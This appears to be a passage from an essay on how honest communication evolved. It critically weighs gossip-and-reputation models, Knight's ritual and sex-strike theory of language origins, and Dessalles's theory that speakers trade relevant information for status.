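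People also need rules for judging what they hear. Refusing to help a known cheat is reasonable, but it could look selfish to someone who doesn't know about the cheating. Theorists have identified eight sets of rules, the "leading eight", that can keep cooperation stable. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) extends this work to various kinds of error and the option of costly punishment.

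We can apply the same reasoning to honesty by treating a true statement as the help and what the speaker could have gained by lying as *c*. *q* then also depends on whether anyone discovers the lie, because people can't warn others about a lie they haven't noticed.

### Gossip is cheap talk too

So far we have assumed that the reports are true. But a false story about a neighbour takes no more effort than a true one, and it may benefit the teller more. A gossiper can lie to damage a rival or to vouch for a brother who cheats. Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008) point out in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness* that if everyone relied completely on single pieces of gossip, cheats could lie about their own behaviour and collect help intended for cooperators. People could gossip about the liars, but that gossip would have to be honest too.

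An honest gossiper also has reasons to keep quiet. Victims are tempted to be second-order free-riders, leaving the warning to someone else. Gossip also gives away valuable information, which is partly why the psychologist Michele Gelfand asked "What's in it for gossipers?" in an interview with Stanford University (2024).

In *Old wives' tales* (1998), the anthropologist Camilla Power raised the honesty problem against Dunbar. A monkey that spends an hour grooming one ally can't spend that hour on another, so grooming is some evidence of commitment. Talk saves time, but a speaker can flatter a dozen people in that hour and be loyal to none of them. Power argued that gossip therefore needs some prior guarantee of trust, which she thought came from rituals that demand a lot of their participants. Hess and Hagen (2006), in *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity*, similarly argue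 that a signalling system that takes as little effort as language could have evolved only if most communication was already honest.

### Comparing stories

Listeners can protect themselves by asking several people. If each gossiper is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a listener who believes the majority of three will be right about 90% of the time. But if each gossiper is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only 35% of the time. Comparing stories helps if most gossip is honest and makes things worse if most of it is false. It doesn't help if all three heard the story from the same rival.

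Sommerfeld and colleagues tested the value of multiple sources with 132 biology students. A student could give up 1.25 euros so that another student would receive 2 euros. Before deciding, the student saw either the other student's six previous decisions, one short comment by somebody who had seen those decisions, or three such comments by different people. The other student's past generosity explained 98% of the variation in help when students read three comments, compared with 61% for one comment and 46% for the decisions themselves. These percentages come from the averages of only six groups of students, so the differences are less certain than they look.

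The researchers also selected comments in advance and showed them to students. When two comments were positive and one was negative, 71% of students helped, compared with 32% when two were negative and one was positive. A lone liar would therefore have had limited influence if the other gossipers were honest. But as Sommerfeld and colleagues acknowledge, nobody in the experiment had any reason to lie.

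Everyday gossip may get less scrutiny. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, Dores Cruz and colleagues (2021) collected reports of 5,284 instances of gossip from 309 people in the Netherlands. People mostly believed what they heard, and hearing the same gossip more often didn't make them believe it more. That could be sensible, since an often-repeated rumour may still come from a single source. *Children are sensitive to the number of sources when relying on gossip* reports that even children consider how many people a story comes from.

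### Do liars lose their audience?

Gossipers have reputations of their own, and a gossiper known for lying might lose influence. This can deter lies only if listeners detect them and then treat the liar worse. Fonseca and Peters, in *Is It Costly to Deceive?*, conclude that people are good at detecting gossipers' lies but may not reward honesty.

An earlier experiment by Sommerfeld and colleagues (2007) is also discouraging. Students in 14 groups of nine read gossip about another player, sometimes with an invented comment about the person who wrote it. Whether the comment was positive or negative made no significant difference to how often they helped the player. They may have thought that an unpleasant person can still give an accurate report, so the experiment doesn't directly test how people treat known liars.

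The same experiment showed that gossip can influence people who already have the facts. When students saw all six of a player's previous decisions, they helped 62% of the time. Adding an invented positive comment to the same kind of record raised this to 75%, and adding a negative one lowered it to 50%. A liar might therefore do some harm even when listeners are well informed.

Honest gossipers can also get a bad reputation. In *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, Giardini and colleagues (2021) note that being known as a gossipmonger has several disadvantages. If people dislike gossipers whether or not they are honest, they discourage true warnings as well as false ones.

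### Why gossip at all?

Xinyue Pan, Gelfand and colleagues (2024) offer an answer to Gelfand's question in *Explaining the evolution of gossip*. They simulated a population in which some individuals passed on information about others' reputations. Individuals benefited from cooperating with these gossipers, because gossipers could tell others how they had been treated. Gossipers therefore did well and became more common, which kept information about reputations circulating and sustained cooperation.

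This gives each gossiper a private benefit that silent free-riders don't get, so it could solve the second-order free-rider problem. It is less helpful in explaining why gossip would be honest. One of the researchers, Dana Nau, told Maryland Today that information from gossip can be very useful, "assuming the information is honest". A gossiper who praises everyone who treats her well, however badly they treat others, would also give people a reason to be nice to her, but her listeners would trust the wrong people.

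Whether a gossiper tells the truth should depend partly on her stake in the people involved. Suppose her foraging partner cheats, and if a newcomer trusts him, the partner will gain 3 and the newcomer will lose 6. If her stake in her partner is 1/2 and her stake in the newcomer is 1/10, a truthful warning loses her 1.5 through her partner and gains her only 0.6 through the newcomer. She does better to keep quiet or vouch for her partner. If the stakes were reversed, she would do better to warn the newcomer. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* models gossip along these lines, as a signal whose honesty depends on the gossiper's ties to the listener and the target.

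People in experiments respond to these incentives. In one of the two studies in *Nasty and Noble Notes*, some participants could profit if an uncooperative person went on to exploit the listener. They lied about that person about as often as they stayed silent, and told the truth less often than either. In the other study, silence was the most common choice. Participants who had a stake in how the listener fared gossiped more, and were especially likely to report cooperative behaviour truthfully. So gossip seems to be most trustworthy when the gossiper already has a reason to care what happens to the listener, which weakens it as an independent foundation for honesty.

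### How much false gossip is too much?

Gossip can be useful without being completely reliable. In the earlier example, where helping costs 1 and brings 4, suppose that a fraction *e* of reports are the opposite of the truth. Some helpers now get a bad name and some cheats get a good one. People refuse to help anyone with a bad name, and nobody blames them for it. A helper gives and receives help unless a false report intervenes, so she averages 3(1 − *qe*). A cheat receives help unless a true report intervenes, and so averages 4[1 − *q*(1 − *e*)]. Helping is better if

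*q* > 1/(4 − 7*e*).

| Share of reports that are false | How often people must have a report about each other |
|---|---|
| 0% | more than 25% of the time |
| 20% | more than 38% |
| 40% | more than 83% |
| 43% or more | no amount is enough |

With these numbers, cooperation can survive a lot of false gossip if people gossip more. More detailed models support this. In a model by Mari Kawakatsu and colleagues, from *Mechanistic model shows how much gossip is needed to foster social cooperation* (2024), random errors meant that the population had to gossip for longer to keep cooperation stable. In *On the reliability of unreliable information*, Rauwolf found that highly uncertain gossip could sustain cooperation in a model where individuals interact across space. In an experiment that Fonseca and Peters published in 2018, the possibility of gossip made people behave better even when the gossip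 wasn't always accurate.

Random errors in gossip are easier to cope with than deliberate lies, because an error is as likely to hurt a cheat as to help him, while a cheat's loyal friends will lie to defend him every time. The title of *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* states a conclusion that fits this. Giardini and colleagues treat it as an open question how much dishonesty, and what kind, a reputation system can tolerate before it breaks down.

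### Notes, votes and fines

Gossip can still be a strong deterrent when people have little reason to lie. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, had 216 people play a game in groups of four. In each round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common fund. The researchers doubled the fund and divided it equally, so each point contributed returned only half a point to the player who gave it. Everyone played six rounds under each of three sets of rules, with new partners every round.

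In the basic game, players contributed an average of 17.5 of their 60 points. When they could send a note about one of their partners to that person's next group, the average rose to 29.8. It rose to 42.9 when players could also vote to exclude someone from the next round. Contributions fell from round to round in the first two games but increased in the third. Players who had been excluded gave about 3 points more when they came back.

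In the game that allowed notes but not exclusion, players took 85% of their chances to write a note, even though they would not meet the same partners again in that game. Second-order free-riding may therefore be a minor problem when a warning takes only a moment and the target has little chance to retaliate.

Wu and colleagues (2016) compared gossip with punishment in a similar four-round game. Some players could send notes about other players to those players' future partners, and some could give up 1 point to take 3 points from another player. The option to gossip increased cooperation overall, while the option to punish did so only in the last two rounds. Gossip may thus discourage bad behaviour with less sacrifice than the direct punishment of liars discussed earlier.

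But Feinberg's players were deciding how generous to be, not whether to tell the truth, and the computer showed them exactly what their partners had contributed. Outside the lab, people who are deceived often don't know it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that gossip makes people more cooperative, but only indirect evidence that it makes them more truthful.

### Gossip among foragers and ranchers

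Outside the laboratory, people seem to use gossip to regulate each other's behaviour, even though gossipers have friends to protect and neighbours who may take revenge. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner compared 174 conversations among the Ju/'hoansi, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, and drew on 68 translated texts. According to Szala and colleagues, her 2014 study suggests that these conversations centred on how economic matters and gossip regulate social relations. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed ranchers in California and found that they too enforced their norms through gossip.

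These cases show that gossip can help regulate a community even when people have conflicting interests. They are weaker evidence about lying, since neighbours also criticise people for being stingy, lazy or careless with their cattle.

### Could the first speakers gossip?

The students, ranchers and Ju/'hoansi all grew up with language. A speaker who warns someone that a man lied last winter must be able to refer to an absent person, a past event, and the difference between what the man said and what was true. The first speakers probably couldn't do any of this, so fear of such gossip can't explain why their words were honest.

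Dunbar's theory partly avoids this difficulty because it starts with sounds that have little meaning, which can please a listener without being true or false. But once the sounds carry news about who can be trusted, Power's objection applies, and the pleasure of vocal grooming gives the listener no reason to believe the news.

Simpler warnings might have come first. If a cheated hunter growled whenever the cheat approached, onlookers could learn to avoid the cheat without being told what he had done. But a hunter could also growl at an honest rival. Onlookers would have more reason to believe a growl from a relative or from a partner who needed them. People who were neither related nor dependent on each other would need some other reason to trust it.

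## Did costly ritual create the trust that cheap words need?

According to Knight, people who were neither related nor dependent on each other came to trust each other's words through ritual, such as group initiations, funerals and dances. *Sex and Language as Pretend-Play* (Knight, 1999) contrasts speech, which is quick, quiet and unemotional, with ritual, which is loud, repetitive and emotional and takes a lot of energy. Mourners can't replace wailing with a calm remark that they are sad, because wailing is convincing only if it looks impossible to hold back. Knight thinks people can rely on words that take little effort to say because they have already earned each other's trust through the greater effort of ritual.

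### The price of joining

A group that shares food, help and information is worth joining, even for someone who plans to take what they can and leave. Knight argues that groups keep such people out by making it hard to join. The secret societies of Aboriginal Australian men required a bloody and painful initiation, and going through with it showed commitment.

Suppose that someone who joins a group to cheat once and leave gains 10, while someone who stays gains 40 over the years. Without an initiation, both will join. If the initiation is as bad as losing 25, the cheat would end up 15 worse off by joining and the lasting member 15 better off. Any loss between 10 and 40 would likewise keep the cheat out and still make joining worthwhile for the lasting member. The initiation hurts both equally, unlike a peacock's train as Zahavi saw it, and sorts people by how much they expect to gain from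 belonging.

This could be enough to make listening worthwhile. In the earlier chimpanzee example, calls were worth heeding only if more than 75% were true. If 60% of those who want to join are honest people who mean to stay, and the rest are cheats who always lie, members of an open group should ignore each other. If joining means a loss of 25, only the honest people apply, and members can believe what they hear.

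Once members have gone through the initiation, however, its hardship can't stop them from lying later. They need to fear losing the benefits that remain. If those benefits are worth 40 and a lie gains 5, lying is worthwhile only if the chance of expulsion is below one in eight. A liar who moves to another group has to go through another initiation, which partly answers Knight's point that liars can always find new victims. But if a liar can take 5 from each of thirty members before anyone notices, for a total of 150, no initiation that honest people would accept is hard enough to keep the liar out. The initiation therefore works only if members also tell each other about lies.

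Knight says that heavier costs are better in principle, but in this example a cost of 11 keeps cheats out as well as a cost of 39 does, and members lose less. In *The Origins of Symbolic Culture*, Knight (2010) describes a more precise version of the idea from the anthropologist Richard Sosis, who expects the cost to depend on how likely people are to defect. This could explain why some groups demand much more than others.

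Another difficulty is that many initiations are compulsory, and an ordeal that every boy has to go through doesn't reveal which boys are willing. In the 1999 chapter, Knight describes initiation as coercive and says its purpose is to make the group's gods and rules feel real. Knight compares this to a family gathering where nobody wants to play Monopoly. Offering people Monopoly money won't persuade them, so someone has to turn off the television and clear away the food. On this account, the ordeal changes people instead of revealing who is willing. An ordeal could do both, but evidence that it does one is not evidence that it does the other.

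### From performance to words

Knight then argues that trust lets people signal with less effort, as in the "conspiratorial whispering" of Krebs and Dawkins. A signal normally has to be both noticeable and believable, but members of a trusting group only need to make themselves clear, so they can shorten their performances. A hunter might begin by acting out an entire antelope, then act out only the horns, and end up with a gesture or sound that is linked to the animal only by convention, so an outsider wouldn't recognise it.

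Knight compares words to banknotes. A banknote is a worthless piece of paper that people accept because courts, police and printing controls back it. Hunter-gatherers have no courts or police, but Knight argues that their rituals back words in the same way.

Trust also allows people to build sentences. A listener who demanded proof of every word would never hear a whole sentence, and could learn nothing about absent things. Knight thinks metaphor shows this particularly clearly, because a metaphor is literally false. If someone says that a rival is a snake, a suspicious listener will reject the statement as false, while a trusting one will work out what the speaker meant. Knight adds that much of grammar began as metaphors that wore down through use. For example, English speakers use a verb of motion to describe the future when they say that it is "going to" rain.

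The argument seems weaker for metaphor than for talk about absent things. Nobody is likely to act as if the rival were a real snake, so the listener needs patience more than trust. A false report that the rival stole some meat is far more dangerous because it sounds exactly like a true one.

### Oaths, promises and gods

In Knight's example, a hunter says that there are three bison over the hill, and the others doubt it. The hunter can swear by the Great Spirit, perhaps drawing blood with a knife. A speaker whom the group already trusts can leave out the oath, but only because that speaker earned that trust in earlier rituals.

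Knight thinks promises depend on the group in the same way. In Knight's view, a known liar who says "I promise" hasn't made a promise, because a promise is a contract that the community has to recognise. This seems too strong. People blame liars for breaking promises, which would make no sense if the promises never existed. But one person couldn't invent promising alone, and a promise is worth more if other people will hold the speaker to it.

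The anthropologist Roy Rappaport, whose work influenced Knight, thought language was dangerous because people can use it to lie and to imagine alternatives to the rules they live by. His remedy was religious ritual that people repeat in the same form every time. Knight quotes Rappaport's argument that no society can rely on words unless it also establishes "The Word", by which Rappaport meant a sacred statement that nobody in the community may deny. Once ritual has made this statement unquestionable, people can use it to vouch for other statements.

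Belief in the Great Spirit could make a hunter more honest about whether there are bison over the hill, even though it doesn't make the claim easier to check. Someone who expects a god to punish false oaths has a reason to avoid even lies that no human will discover. Ordinary punishment can't provide that reason, since it depends on somebody finding out. However, this only works if the speaker believes in the god, and a cheat who doesn't can swear as solemnly as anyone.

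### The sex strike

None of this explains why people began to perform costly rituals. Knight developed a much more speculative answer with Camilla Power and the archaeologist Ian Watts.

Human brains grew rapidly from about half a million years ago, and babies with large brains need a lot of food and care. Mothers therefore had more to gain from men who stayed and helped. But everyone could see when a woman was menstruating, and therefore likely to be fertile soon. A dominant man could use this information to leave a pregnant or nursing partner for someone who could conceive.

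According to the theory, women defeated this strategy by painting themselves red whenever one of them menstruated, so that men could no longer choose between them. With the support of their male relatives, they then held what Knight calls a "sex strike", refusing sex to outside men who wouldn't go hunting and bring back meat.

In Knight's account, the women had to make their refusal unmistakable. An animal looking for a mate shows that it is the right species, the right sex and at the right time. Women on strike would therefore show the opposite by dancing as animals, as males, and as if all of them were menstruating. The men had good reason to resist this message, so the display had to be loud and spectacular. The performers had no reason to resist each other's pretence, so among themselves they could shorten it into signs that took little effort. Ritual and words thus have a common origin,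 with the full display directed at outsiders and the shortened signs used within the group.

### Myths and red ochre

The theory predicts that the sacred figures of hunter-gatherers will mix up species, sexes, or life and death. Knight finds a good match in the Eland Bull Dance of the Kalahari San, which celebrates a girl's first menstruation. The women dance as elands, which are large antelopes, and identify the girl with a male one. The Rainbow Snake of Aboriginal Australia is also both male and female. In *Language co-evolved with the rule of law*, Knight (2007) challenges critics to find a sacred figure among hunter-gatherers that doesn't fit the pattern, and says that nobody has claimed to have found one.

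This test may be too easy to pass. Supernatural beings are usually strange, and a god with an animal's head would fit the prediction even if there had never been a sex strike. The Eland Bull Dance is stronger evidence because it combines menstruation, a change of sex and a change of species in one ritual. But Knight cites archaeologists who trace continuity in San material culture back only about 25,000 years. In the 1998 chapter, he dates the start of the human cultural revolution to about 130,000 years ago, which leaves a gap of about 100,000 years.

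Whitehead, who is sympathetic to the theory, says it also implies that worldwide myths about a time when women ruled have some basis in history. Such myths are even harder to date. Men could also have invented them to justify their own rule.

Another prediction is that people began using blood-red pigment early. Red ochre, a mineral pigment, survives well, and Knight lists several African finds of it.

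| Find | Approximate age |
|---|---|
| Ochre at some sites in the tropics | 250,000 to 300,000 years |
| Ground red ochre at Pinnacle Point, South Africa | at least 164,000 years |
| Pierced shells with traces of red pigment at the Grotte des Pigeons, North Africa | 82,000 years |
| Engraved ochre and pierced shells at Blombos Cave, South Africa | 70,000 years |

People began to use ochre regularly at around the time modern humans appeared, and they ground and used the deepest reds most intensively. Some pieces have a sharp edge, as if used like crayons to draw clear lines, probably on skin. Knight says most archaeologists accept that the pigments and shells were for personal decoration.

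All of this fits the theory, but we can't tell from ochre who wore it or what they meant by it. Knight argues that women must have used it first, because men had little to gain by disguising their biological state. This is a deduction from the theory, not an archaeological finding. People might have painted themselves red to attract mates, frighten enemies or show which group they belonged to.

Archaeologists also disagree about when people began to use symbols. Richard Klein puts this at about 50,000 years ago and attributes it to a genetic mutation, in which case the older ochre had nothing to do with symbols. Francesco d'Errico thinks the ability existed 300,000 to 400,000 years ago in the common ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks see a slow and patchy development in Africa over 300,000 years, with no revolution. Knight reasonably objects to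 Klein's view that no biologist would explain the communication of elephants or honeybees by a single mutation. But gradual development would be a problem for Knight too, since according to the 2007 article the change in society had to be all or nothing.

Even if the sex strike never happened, costly initiation rituals could still have created the trust that made words believable, though we would need another explanation of how the rituals began.

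### Fooling animals and laughing at people

Knight's later work addresses a different gap in the theory. Before our ancestors could speak, they had to gain enough control over their voices to call without feeling the matching emotion. But an ape with such control would be a better liar, so its companions should have stopped listening.

In *Wild Voices*, Knight and Lewis (2017) suggest that humans first used vocal deception against other animals. Early humans had poor weapons, so they kept predators away by making a wide variety of sounds. This led to singing in chorus, mainly by women, and to imitating animal calls, mainly by men scavenging or hunting. Humans then used the same skills honestly among themselves, which Knight and Lewis call "reversal".

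Jerome Lewis bases part of this on fieldwork with the Mbendjele, forest hunter-gatherers in Central Africa. As Knight reports, Mbendjele hunters imitate animals to lure them within range, and the animals are fooled repeatedly. Back in camp, the hunters use the same imitations to act out the hunt. The other hunters aren't fooled, and they enjoy the performance.

This plausibly explains how people could gain control of their voices without losing their companions' trust. It explains the ability to speak better than it explains honesty, because a hunter who can imitate a leopard for fun can also do it to scare others away from food. Knight and Lewis seem to accept this, since they argue that language couldn't begin to evolve until ritual had established trust across the community.

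Equality may have helped to build that trust. A chimpanzee that tells stronger rivals where the food is will probably lose the food. Knight, in *The evolutionary emergence of laughter as a levelling mechanism*, describes African hunter-gatherers who keep each other equal by laughing at anyone who misbehaves. Older women are especially good at this, mimicking the culprit to make everyone else laugh. Knight thinks this laughter is the reverse of mobbing in other primates, with the same many-against-one pattern but without the fear. According to the abstract for a 2025 University of Bristol talk, *Laughter and the evolutionary emergence of language*, laughter helped to create the trust and shared understanding that words require. Singing may also have helped. In Knight (2016), *Origin of language lies in song*, Lewis interprets the many-voiced singing of the BaYaka forest people, which nobody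 directs, as an expression of their equality.

Laughter has an advantage over the other penalties for lying. Most people join in gladly, so a group has less trouble finding someone to punish the liar. But if a few grandmothers can keep a camp in order by making fun of people, it's less clear why the group would also need painful rituals to create trust.

### Does costly ritual build trust today?

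Sosis and Eric Bressler tested the theory on nineteenth-century American communes in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003). Members of a commune can live off everyone else's work, so communes need a way to keep out people who don't intend to contribute. Religious communes that demanded more sacrifices of their members tended to last longer, but secular communes showed no such pattern. Sacrifice alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough, which fits Rappaport's emphasis on the sacred. It is less certain that the sacrifices caused the religious communes to last, since a commune whose members were already devoted could have demanded more of them.

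The anthropologist Eleanor Power (not Camilla Power of the ochre theory) studied two villages in South India in *Social support networks and religiosity in rural South India* (2017). People who worshipped regularly and took part in more demanding public rituals were more likely to support others, and to have relationships in which support went both ways. *Content, Cost and Context* (Barker, Power and colleagues, 2019) describes one such ritual, in which villagers walk across hot coals, risking burns, and gossip if they fall. It also counts regular worship as a possible signal, since worshippers give up time and make offerings. If quiet, repeated acts like these build trust, groups may not need ordeals.

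In *Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (2013), Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues studied a Hindu festival in Mauritius at which some worshippers pierce their bodies. They reported that people who had taken part in the painful ritual gave away more money afterwards than people who had attended a collective prayer. People who had only watched were generous too. Screening can't explain the watchers' generosity, because they had not gone through the pain themselves. Their generosity fits better with Knight's other idea, that ritual changes how people feel about their group.

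These studies measured cooperation, support and giving, and people can be generous with money but careless with the truth. The participants had also grown up with language and religion. Knight acknowledges that Sosis has mainly studied communities that already had symbolic culture, but replies that the same reasoning can in principle apply to the first rituals. He notes that Candace Alcorta and Sosis have used it to interpret the African ochre. His reply is reasonable, but while the modern studies make it more believable that ritual could have built trust among early humans, they don't show that it did.

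### Which came first?

An obvious objection to Knight's theory is that many rituals seem to need language. People can't swear by the Great Spirit without words, or without having heard of it. Even the meaning of a sacrifice depends on what people already understand. Barker and colleagues give the example of ultra-Orthodox Jewish men in Israel who stay in religious seminaries past the age of 40, which defers military service and keeps them extremely poor. This shows commitment to the community in Israel, but in the United States, where there is no draft, staying so long suggests that something is wrong with the man.

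Knight replies that ritual, unlike words, can work on people who haven't agreed to anything. Drumming, dancing and pain affect the body directly, and people can pretend to be animals without speaking. This is a good answer for the earliest rituals, but it doesn't cover gods and promises, which probably had to develop alongside language, each making the other more elaborate.

The linguist Derek Bickerton defended the opposite view, that a mutation gave humans grammar, which then allowed them to talk about things nobody can see. Knight, Power and Watts argue that this gets the order wrong, because speech is effective only among people who already cooperate. Knight illustrates the point with two chimpanzees, Booee and Bruno, whom researchers taught some American Sign Language in the 1970s. When one had fruit, the other would sign for some, and the first would run away with it. The chimpanzees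 had signs but no reason to respond to them. This shows that signs aren't enough, but it doesn't show that ritual was what they lacked, since kinship or dependence on a partner might also have persuaded them to share.

Another objection is that people can keep each other honest without costly displays. Barker and colleagues, who include Sosis, list several ways this can happen, such as when the sender and receiver share interests or meet repeatedly, or when an audience punishes anyone it catches lying. Knight replies that second-order free-riders would leave the punishing to others. The political scientist Robert Axelrod found in a simulation that punishment could be stable if people also punished these free-riders. Modern societies use taxes to pay police and judges to punish people, but early humans couldn't.

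But ritual doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody still has to turn away people who refuse the ordeal and expel members who lie. Knight's solution is again the sex strike, in which women gain directly by refusing sex to men who don't help. Knight cites simulations by Catherine Key and Leslie Aiello in which males cooperated with females, even without a guaranteed return, if raising young demanded far more of females than of males and females could shut out males who didn't cooperate. This could explain why women would punish unhelpful men. It is less clear why they would punish someone who lied about bison in the same way. A woman could also gain by secretly breaking the strike, although Knight argues that she would risk being left alone with a baby.

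Finally, the theory has trouble explaining why people are honest with strangers from outside their group. Ritual groups can be much larger than families or circles of friends, so Knight can explain why people believe fellow members they have never met. But Knight also writes that people are on speaking terms only with those who "share the same gods", and expects them to hide information from everyone else. Travellers who ask for directions in a foreign country usually get an honest answer, even from people who don't share their gods.

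Even within the group, commitment gives members a stronger reason to avoid lying than to speak. An initiated member who never says anything useful has not broken an oath. To explain why members talk so much, Knight uses Dessalles's idea that listeners reward good information with status.

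## Do people share information to win status?

A listener can immediately reward a speaker with status, whether or not the two are relatives, partners or members of the same ritual group. In *Altruism, Status, and the Origin of Relevance*, Dessalles (1998) proposed that this reward resolves two paradoxes about ordinary conversation.

The first, familiar paradox is that speakers give away valuable information, even to their competitors. The second is that people behave as if news had a negative value. Listeners should beg for valuable news, but speakers get frustrated when nobody lets them tell it, and listeners often respond with criticism instead of thanks.

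### "31 times 3 is 93"

Both paradoxes concern relevant information. If someone announces in the middle of a conversation that 31 times 3 is 93, the others will understand and agree, but they will probably say "So what?" because the remark is irrelevant.

The best-known theory of relevance comes from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson. As Dessalles describes it, a remark is more relevant the more conclusions a hearer can draw from it. "Mary bought a new car" is relevant to someone who can conclude that Mary will now visit every weekend. But a hearer can also draw many conclusions from "31 times 3 is 93", such as that 93 isn't a prime number, and that remark is irrelevant. Sperber and Wilson could answer that these conclusions aren't worth the effort of drawing them. The example therefore shows that the number of conclusions isn't enough to make a remark relevant, but it doesn't show that their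 theory is wrong.

Dessalles studied many hours of conversation and concluded that a speaker can open a topic only by pointing out something improbable, something desirable or undesirable, or something inconsistent. For example, it is inconsistent for a blind man to follow a guided tour of a Monet exhibition, so a visitor who notices him will want to tell a friend. The friend can reply relevantly by reducing the inconsistency, for instance by suggesting that the man was a painter before he lost his sight.

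The same sentence can be relevant for different reasons. "There's water here" is good news in a desert, bad news next to a leaking pipe, and a surprise at the bottom of an old well. It is a puzzle to a child who sees drops form inside a glass placed over a candle. At a dinner table, with no such background, listeners don't see why it was worth saying.

Dessalles later replaced improbability with the more precise idea of unexpectedness. An event is unexpected if it is harder to explain than to describe. Télécom Paris' *The fundamentals of language*, an account of his research, gives the example of a lottery in which the winning numbers are consecutive. Such a draw is as likely as any other. But if the lottery draws 6 numbers from 49, it takes about 24 yes-or-no questions to identify an ordinary draw and only about 6 to identify which run of consecutive numbers came up, and this difference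 makes the consecutive draw worth talking about.

This definition is broad enough to cover even talk about the weather, which people tend to present as unusual, for example by saying that the rain has gone on for longer than normal. Dessalles takes this as evidence that speakers feel obliged to be relevant, but a critic could say that a theory is hard to disprove if it counts ordinary rain as unexpected. A better test is to make a remark that the definition rules out, such as telling friends that the table is made of wood, and see how they react.

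### How much talk is about the unexpected?

*Have you anything unexpected to say?* (2010) reports that people spend a third of their talking time on unexpected events. Dessalles had measured this in *Spontaneous narrative behaviour in homo sapiens* (2008), using 17 hours of recordings of a French middle-class family at meals between 1978 and 1988. A computer selected 150 two-minute excerpts at random, and Dessalles classified what someone was saying in the middle of each.

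About 60% of the excerpts were conversation, and the rest were silence, inaudible speech, offers of food and so on. Stories about past events made up 19% of the conversation, and remarks drawing attention to something present made up another 7%. The remaining 74% was discussion of problems, such as who would be the next prime minister. Events therefore made up 26% of the conversation, or only about two dozen excerpts. With a sample of this size, the true share in the recordings could easily be anywhere from 17% to 35%.

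Suzanne Eggins and Diana Slade found a higher share of storytelling, 43.4%, in three hours of coffee-break conversation at three workplaces. Figures between a quarter and two fifths so far seem reasonable, though they come from a few groups of people in similar societies. Dessalles also compared French with Japanese conversation and found no significant difference in how much people talk about abnormal situations.

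These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that people talk mainly to pass on useful facts. An unexpected event is by definition unlikely to happen again, so hearing about it seldom has a specific use. Dessalles argues that relevant remarks are nevertheless more likely to be useful than irrelevant ones, because news of an improbable event may correct the listener's idea of what is likely, and pointing out an inconsistency may expose a false belief.

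### Why not simply swap information?

The obvious explanation, that people give news to get news back, failed in a simulation of 500 individuals by Dessalles (2000) in *Language and Hominid Politics*. One gene made individuals give information to someone else, and another made them reciprocate when they received it. Both behaviors carried a penalty. Those who took information without giving any back did better, so reciprocation became rare, and then speaking died out too.

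Speakers did better if they could remember who had reciprocated, but in most versions the rates of speaking and reciprocating kept rising and falling. When speakers were common, individuals benefited from waiting for others to give them information first. Dessalles then added speakers who gave only 80% as much information as the others, and neither kind clearly won. He concluded that such an exchange couldn't have led our ancestors to anything as elaborate as language.

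Free first gifts would have been a smaller problem in a band of 28 adults, where everyone would soon know who was stingy. The better argument against reciprocity is how people behave in conversation. If speakers wanted repayment, they would check whether their listeners were likely to repay them, but listeners do most of the checking.

### Listeners as customers

Dessalles compares conversation to scientific publishing. Scientists work hard to give their best ideas to their closest competitors, because other scientists reward good papers with recognition. He thinks people in conversation likewise unknowingly trade relevant information for a little status. This resolves both paradoxes, since the information keeps its value and the speaker gets status in return.

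If listeners give status in exchange for information, they have reason to check it, and Dessalles finds them doing this in two ways. First, they play down the surprise. In a conversation recorded by the linguist Deborah Tannen, someone recalls the Loud Family, characters in a television comedy who all talk very loudly, and a listener replies that lots of people in New York talk like that. Second, listeners point out inconsistencies. In a French conversation, a speaker remembers first seeing a tape recorder at the age of about ten. A listener who knows that the speaker's mother taught languages asks whether even she had no tape recorder.

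Children also seem to care who gets the credit. One boy announces that there are hot-air balloons in the sky again, and another says he already knows. The first boy tells him to shut up, says he is talking to the others, and repeats the news to his father. Dessalles adds that people who pass on a good observation usually say whose it was, as scientists do when they cite a paper.

Some of these replies could also be attempts to help. In another of Dessalles's examples, a woman mistakes cold clothes in a cupboard for wet ones, and her companion says, "It isn't wet. It's cold." Dessalles points out that the reply contains no news and only cancels hers. But it also saves her from drying clothes that are already dry. A few chosen excerpts can't show whether people more often reply this way to help or to win status.

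A listener who exposes a false story protects everyone who heard it, so each listener is tempted to leave the job to someone else. Punishment and gossip do not solve this problem. In a 2011 commentary, Dessalles argued that people reason in public to advertise their ability to detect lies and errors. If he is right, listeners who check stories also gain status, so they have a reason to do the job themselves.

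### Why would listeners pay?

The 1998 version was weakest in explaining why listeners would give status to good speakers. Giving status means deferring to the speaker, so a listener who enjoyed the news and gave nothing in return would seem to do better. Dessalles suggested possible reasons for giving status, but called this step hypothetical.

In 2000 he proposed a political explanation. Chimpanzees form small alliances to overthrow a dominant male, and our ancestors probably formed larger ones. In a large alliance, physical strength matters less than knowing what is going on, so people do well to follow someone well informed, and relevant talk shows them who that is.

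Dessalles simulated this with several hundred individuals who differed in their ability to give information. Some joined the coalition of the best speaker they had heard, which added to that speaker's status. The member with the most status led each coalition, and coalitions with more able leaders won more. Speaking spread to almost everyone, and so did following good speakers. Speakers who gave their full information replaced those who gave only 80% of it, and individuals who followed good speakers replaced those who followed someone at random.

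The result depends on what Dessalles himself calls a strong assumption, that a single number determined both how well an individual spoke and how well it led. Following good speakers was therefore bound to be wise. In a later summary, Dessalles says individuals in the model will display any quality that goes with coalition success, so the simulation would work just as well for dancing if good dancers made good leaders. The individuals also couldn't lie, because information was only a quantity they gave more or less of.

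### Friends who notice things

By 2008 Dessalles had proposed a more specific reason why early humans valued informed companions. He argued that once people had weapons such as spears, even a weak person could kill a strong one by surprise with little risk, so muscle was poor protection. The safest friends were those who noticed anything unusual and would give a warning in time. People therefore began to show off their alertness by reporting anything unusual they could, even if it was unimportant. *The role of the human political singularity in the emergence of language* (2014) describes this as information replacing muscle in the choice of friends.

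This version explains trivial talk better than the theories in earlier sections. News about a football team doesn't have to be useful, because the listener is judging the speaker's ability to notice things. It may also explain why people tell emotional stories. Someone visibly upset by an accident or an injustice becomes more predictable, and so seems less likely to be dangerous.

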